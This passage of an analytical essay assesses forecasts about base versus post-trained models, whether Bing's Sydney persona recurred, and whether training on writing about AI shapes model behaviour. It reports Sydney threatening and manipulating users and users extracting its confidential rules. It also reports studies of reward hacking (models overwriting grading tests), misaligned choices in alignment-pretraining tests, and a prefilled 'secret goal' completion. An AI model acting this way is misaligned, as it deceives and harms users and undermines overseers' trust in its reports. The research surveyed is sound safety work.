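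Desai and colleagues did not test base models, so a base version of Fable might do better or worse. To compare base and post-trained models, we have to use an easier task, telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six open base models and their post-trained versions on this task, using German texts the models were unlikely to have seen. He also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states.

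The classifiers separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not. Post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity, which measures how far apart they place the two kinds of text, by an average of 0.34 standard deviations. The information was still inside the models, but their answers reflected it poorly. In the two models whose developers had released intermediate versions, the drop happened during supervised fine-tuning.

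Post-training can also make a model better at reporting some things, even if it gets worse at reporting others. When Laubrock asked whether negated statements were true, several base models answered badly, although a classifier could read the truth from their internal states almost perfectly. Post-training fixed those answers.

Janus was right that base models can recognize authors and that this ability would improve. But it has also improved in assistants, so post-training does not generally destroy it. A model's failure to name an author doesn't prove that it lacks the ability.

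### Selecting abilities or adding them

Someone who uses Loom cares about the best of many continuations, while someone who asks an assistant a question usually wants the first answer to be right. Researchers capture the difference with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

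pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's problems. Suppose there are two problems, and a base model solves each of them 5% of the time. A tuned model solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the tuned model scores 45% and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model scores 99.4% and the tuned model 50%. The base model takes the lead at the fourteenth attempt. That lead is useful only if there is a way to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones.

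Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better than the base models on the first attempt, in some cases by nearly 30%. But after tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then passed them on every math benchmark. On one benchmark, the base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained model when each had 128 attempts.

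A model given enough attempts will guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school math problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They saw a similar pattern in code, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. However, the coding comparisons started from models that had already had some post-training, so only the math results are about base models in the strict sense.

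Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, but does not teach it new ones. Another kind of post-training, distillation, did extend what their models could solve. It trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Later work supports much of this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. But the paper also reports that 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which it describes as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as open, and cites a finding that starting a base model's answer with a short cue, such as "Alright", recovers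 much of the gain from reinforcement learning.

The strongest evidence against Yue and colleagues comes from *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning directly to a much larger base model, with a trillion parameters, and tracked pass@1024. This number rose early in training and then leveled off, while accuracy on the first attempt kept climbing. If training only sharpened abilities the base model already had, pass@1024 should have stayed level or fallen. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning first widens the range of problems a model can solve and then makes it more reliable within that range.

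This refutes the claim that reinforcement learning never raises pass@k at large k, but it doesn't quite show that the model learned something absent from the base model. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. Its pass@1024 is about 10%. If training raises the success rate to 1 in 100, pass@1024 becomes almost 100%. On the graph, a very rare ability that has become common looks the same as a new one. *Ring-Zero* itself describes the early gains as patterns that had been dormant since pretraining.

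Plain reinforcement learning has trouble with problems that a model never solves, because when every attempt fails, every attempt gets the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. One way around this is a curriculum, which controls what the model practices on and when. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model past its base model's limit.

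Post-trained systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and volunteers who maintain the proof-checking language Lean confirmed it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

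These proofs make it hard to argue that post-trained systems only retrieve solutions a base model would have found with a few hundred more tries. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish it in 37% of attempts. With 10,000 steps, the first model would need more than 10⁴³ attempts. Real systems can check their work and go back, which changes the numbers but still favors the more reliable model. So even if post-training only selected better steps from those the base model already proposes, it would still produce proofs that no one could ever get from the base model by sampling.

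For the same reason, we can't tell from the proofs whether post-training added any new kind of step. The systems that found them also had newer base models, a lot of computing time and, in Alpöge's case, a mathematician guiding the approach. To separate these causes, someone would have to give the base model the same tools and number of attempts, and see how far it got.

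## Did Sydney return, and do models absorb writing about AI?

Janus's other two claims are that personas like Sydney would return and that models absorb what people write about AI. The claims are closely connected because, if Sydney did return, the most likely cause was that companies trained later models on articles, posts and transcripts about it.

### Bing's Sydney

In *AI #1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) collected many of Sydney's hostile and emotional replies soon after Microsoft released the chatbot. When a user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing, Sydney insisted that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone had a virus. It told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and that he was unhappy in his marriage. It compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

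The chatbot could search the web, so it could read about itself. After Marvin von Hagen posted its confidential rules on Twitter, the chatbot told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you". Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, could not get such replies by copying other people's prompts. He first succeeded by following up on von Hagen's post. When he asked the chatbot to imagine an AI that was its opposite, it produced a second character called Venom. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five messages and restricted what the chatbot could say about itself.

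Janus thought the original rules implied a character who resented them. Forum users called this pattern the Waluigi effect, after a video game character who is the opposite of the hero Luigi. Venom is only a loose example, because a model that writes an opposite on request hasn't broken any rules.

Janus's explanation requires that Sydney had those rules in its prompt. gwern suspected that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned the rules into the model, and that the model had partly invented the prompt users extracted. Janus disagreed, having extracted the text many times without any web search. The text had also changed when Microsoft updated Bing, which would not happen if the model had memorized it in training.

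Gwern's own explanation was that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and quickly fine-tuned a version of GPT-4, partly on old chatbot dialogues. That would have left the base model's whole range of characters in place, including imitations of the wildest people online. Both explanations could be right. Hurried training may have left the hostile character available, and the rules may have made it more likely to appear.

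### Who forecast a return

Janus's comment was mainly an explanation, so the clearest early forecast of Sydney's return came from gwern. Mowshowitz reprinted gwern's forecast that same week, which confirms its date.

Gwern wrote that Sydney was "now immortal", and described two ways it could reach later models. A model that searches the web could find descriptions of Sydney and start to act on them. Every article, tweet and screenshot about Sydney would also help create an easily found Sydney concept in any model trained on internet text. Even if Microsoft deleted every mention of Sydney from its own training data, a search could bring the character back. Gwern thought this would take little text, because the model would not have produced Sydney unless such behavior was already fairly likely.

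So gwern deserves the credit for this forecast, unless someone can point to an earlier statement by janus.

### What counts as a return

A later model might imitate Sydney when a user asks, take on Sydney's identity without being asked, or behave like Sydney for unrelated reasons. Only the first two would show that Sydney had carried over.

Later models can certainly attempt to imitate Sydney. In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) asked 12 models for fairy tales about pairs of animals. Most of the tales were meant to be hidden metaphors for topics such as human–AI coexistence or the model's own situation. Each model wrote under three conditions: with no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), with Bing's original rules, and with only the words "You are Sydney". With six topics and 21 pairs of animals, this gave 12 × 3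 × 6 × 21 = 4,536 texts.

Bing's rules caused the most refusals. Under them, Claude 3 Opus refused to write 59 of its 126 stories and GPT-4o refused 25. Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed out that it was Claude, not Sydney, but still wrote the story.

A newer model may have picked up one of Sydney's habits. The original Sydney often repeated nearly identical phrases, which Milička and Bednářová attribute to a badly chosen sampling method. Newer models don't have that problem, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet, told only that it was Sydney, wrote a passage in which two animals confess their fears in matching sentences. This is a single example, and the paper doesn't count how often the same model writes like that when it hasn't been told it is Sydney.

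The corpus also can't show whether any model would turn into Sydney unprompted, because every Sydney in it was told to be Sydney. Nor can it show how good the imitations are, because Milička and Bednářová did not measure how closely the stories resemble the original Sydney's writing. They included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are closely related to the original, and newer models trained after Sydney became famous. Comparing the two groups could show what the publicity added.

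There is much less evidence of models taking on the Sydney identity without being asked, and all of it is anecdotal. A year and a half after the original comment, gwern (2024), in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, described samples from the largest Llama 3.1 base model as probably the most striking so far. Sydney should be easiest to find in a base model, because no post-training has suppressed it. But gwern doesn't report how many samples were ordinary, and mentions that users could prompt for Sydney by name, which is imitation on request. Gwern also mentions reports of manipulative or threatening replies from Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft's Copilot, and says these possibly derive from the Sydney chats.

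Gwern made two more forecasts in 2024. The first was that Sydney would be stronger in Llama 4, because that model would also learn from images and much of the original text survives only in screenshots. Anyone with both base models could test this by giving them the same prompts and counting how often Sydney appears. The second was that models like ChatGPT and Claude would contain a strong Sydney that was hard to bring out, and that people would dismiss any appearance of it as a product of the prompt. This is much harder to test, because a model without Sydney would look about the same.

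Chatbots have continued to produce hostile replies. In 2024, Google's Gemini ended a conversation about the problems of aging adults by telling the user to die. Gwern's *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory* labels this conversation a "Sydney ending", but Gemini did not call itself Sydney, and the resemblance alone doesn't show why it replied this way. In other cases the cause is more obvious. The directory also lists an article by Piper about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which became what the headline calls a Hitler fan in 2025. The headline attributes this to training on X users and Musk's effort to make Grok right-wing.

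Sydney may have left a clearer trace in what later chatbots wrote about Roose. In a 2024 article, he described trying to repair his "tainted reputation" with chatbots. This suggests later models had picked up a hostile attitude toward him from text about the episode, though it doesn't mean they had become Sydney.

Gwern was right that later models would know Sydney well enough to play the part. The evidence doesn't show that any later assistant has taken on Sydney's identity by itself.

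### The feedback loop

In early 2023 janus posted an excerpt from "Prophecies", a science fiction story janus claimed to have "scryed" rather than written. In the story, whatever people and AIs write becomes training data for the next AI, and "funhouse mirror effects" build up as the process repeats. People know this is happening, so they begin to act with the future AI in mind. The story fairly describes a real loop, since new models do train on text about earlier ones. But it doesn't indicate how strong the effect is or whether it survives post-training.

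In 2025, readers of an essay by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist argued about whether models absorb writing about AI. The essay's central idea is that developers left the assistant character badly underspecified, so models fill it in partly from what people say about language models. One reader agreed with most of the essay but thought post-training would far outweigh the effect of writing about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions. If a model can have only a good persona or a bad one, more writing about bad AI might shift the odds by two bits, a factor of four, while post-training shifts them much more. With invented numbers, if the odds of the bad persona are 1 to 10, two bits make them 4 to 10. Twenty bits of post-training in the other direction then reduce them to about 1 to 2.6 million.

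Another reader objected that many characters would behave well during training. If a good persona and a deceptive one give the same answers throughout training, it cannot change the odds that the earlier text set between them.

A further comment argued that the output of earlier models influences later models more than any discussion of AI does. It also warned that penalizing every mention of Sydney probably wouldn't erase a model's knowledge of Sydney and might teach the model to hide it.

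### Experiments with text about AI

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested the effect in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the user wanted. They generated one set of documents about a Claude that often reward hacks and another about a Claude that never does. The documents discuss the behavior but contain no demonstrations of it, so a model could not copy an example. The researchers then continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other.

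In the largest model of one series, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on documents about the cheating Claude, and fell to 3.5% after training on documents about the honest one. In a Haiku model, from Anthropic's line of smaller models, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set of documents and fell to 2.9% with the second. But the first set did not increase reward hacking in one model, and the second did not reduce it in the smallest model.

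Realistic post-training removed the worst effects. For example, attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code fell to zero or close to it. Reward hacking stayed slightly higher after every kind of post-training, though some of these differences may be noise. Hu and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately. They expect that a company using both in sequence would remove more of the effects.

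Another experiment supports the objection about characters that training can't distinguish. Hu and colleagues took models that showed very little reward-seeking after fine-tuning and trained them in a simple environment that encouraged reward hacking. All of them began to cheat more, but those previously trained on documents about the cheating Claude became substantially more reward-seeking than the others. The documents had left a tendency that appeared only after later training.

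Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Alignment Pretraining*, comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The first trained on about 550 billion tokens of mostly ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most text about AI, including stories about evil machines, and replaced it with other text. The last two trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

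The test described a scenario, such as designing a successor model, and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. For some questions, the synthetic documents covered similar scenarios. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the rest. These are the base models' rates of choosing the misaligned action:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
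| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, even on questions they did not cover. The evidence that stories about bad AI make a model worse is much weaker. On the matching questions, both the unfiltered model and the one with added bad examples were close to the 50% that guessing would give, and on the other questions they did not differ. The filtered model gives better evidence of harm from existing text, since its rates were 14 and 18 points lower. But the filter removed so much that we can't tell whether the harm came from science fiction, safety research or something else.

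Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, by supervised fine-tuning and DPO. On the matching questions, with a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. Some other methods, which added the bad examples closer to the end of training, had lasting harmful effects.

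So post-training doesn't always override the effects of earlier training. But this was a fairly mild test. The safety examples in the post-training were mostly about misuse and toxic content, while the questions were about behaviors such as deception and power-seeking. The post-training included no reinforcement learning, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different random starting points. The results also come from small models choosing between two written options, which is very different from an assistant working with tools for hours.

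Text that no one wrote for such an experiment may also have this effect. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes Anthropic researchers who saw evidence in some of their tests that data from earlier alignment papers had influenced their model's behavior.

Janus was right that text about AI can change a model's behavior as well as its knowledge. It is still unclear how much of the change survives in a large commercial assistant. Tice and colleagues, whose paper is part of the evidence, write that it would not exist without essays by janus and three other writers.

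### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for both Sydney and these experiments. A base model, in this account, learns to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, don't present the idea as new, and they cite janus among several earlier writers. But their account goes further than the vocabulary of *Simulators* because it predicts the effects of training. It predicts that training a model to give a certain reply will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

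This would explain an odd earlier result from other researchers. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests began to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious programmer would slip in a security hole half the time and a decent one 1% of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 50. If the user asked for the hole, both programmers would write it, so the odds would not change.

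Another experiment is closer to janus's claim about absorbing text. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so.

Marks and colleagues also wrote the opening line of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which was about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training would encourage this goal. The experiment doesn't show that Claude had a secret goal, because the researchers introduced the idea and the model only filled in what the goal was.

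Researchers also found some evidence inside the models. In versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned, an internal feature strongly controlled the bad behavior, and the same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Marks and colleagues say that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence the personas of current assistants, which is close to what gwern forecast, but they give no measurements.

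Some results fit the account less well. In one test, a user says that a coin flip will decide between a harmless math problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The text stops just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words rather than the Assistant's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the side that led to the math problem 88% of the time, and with the other side 1% of the time. Over 50 variations of the test, its base model typically gave each side about 50%. So post-training had changed more than how the Assistant speaks. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters, or that the model itself may have acquired preferences. They don't think there is enough evidence yet to tell which.
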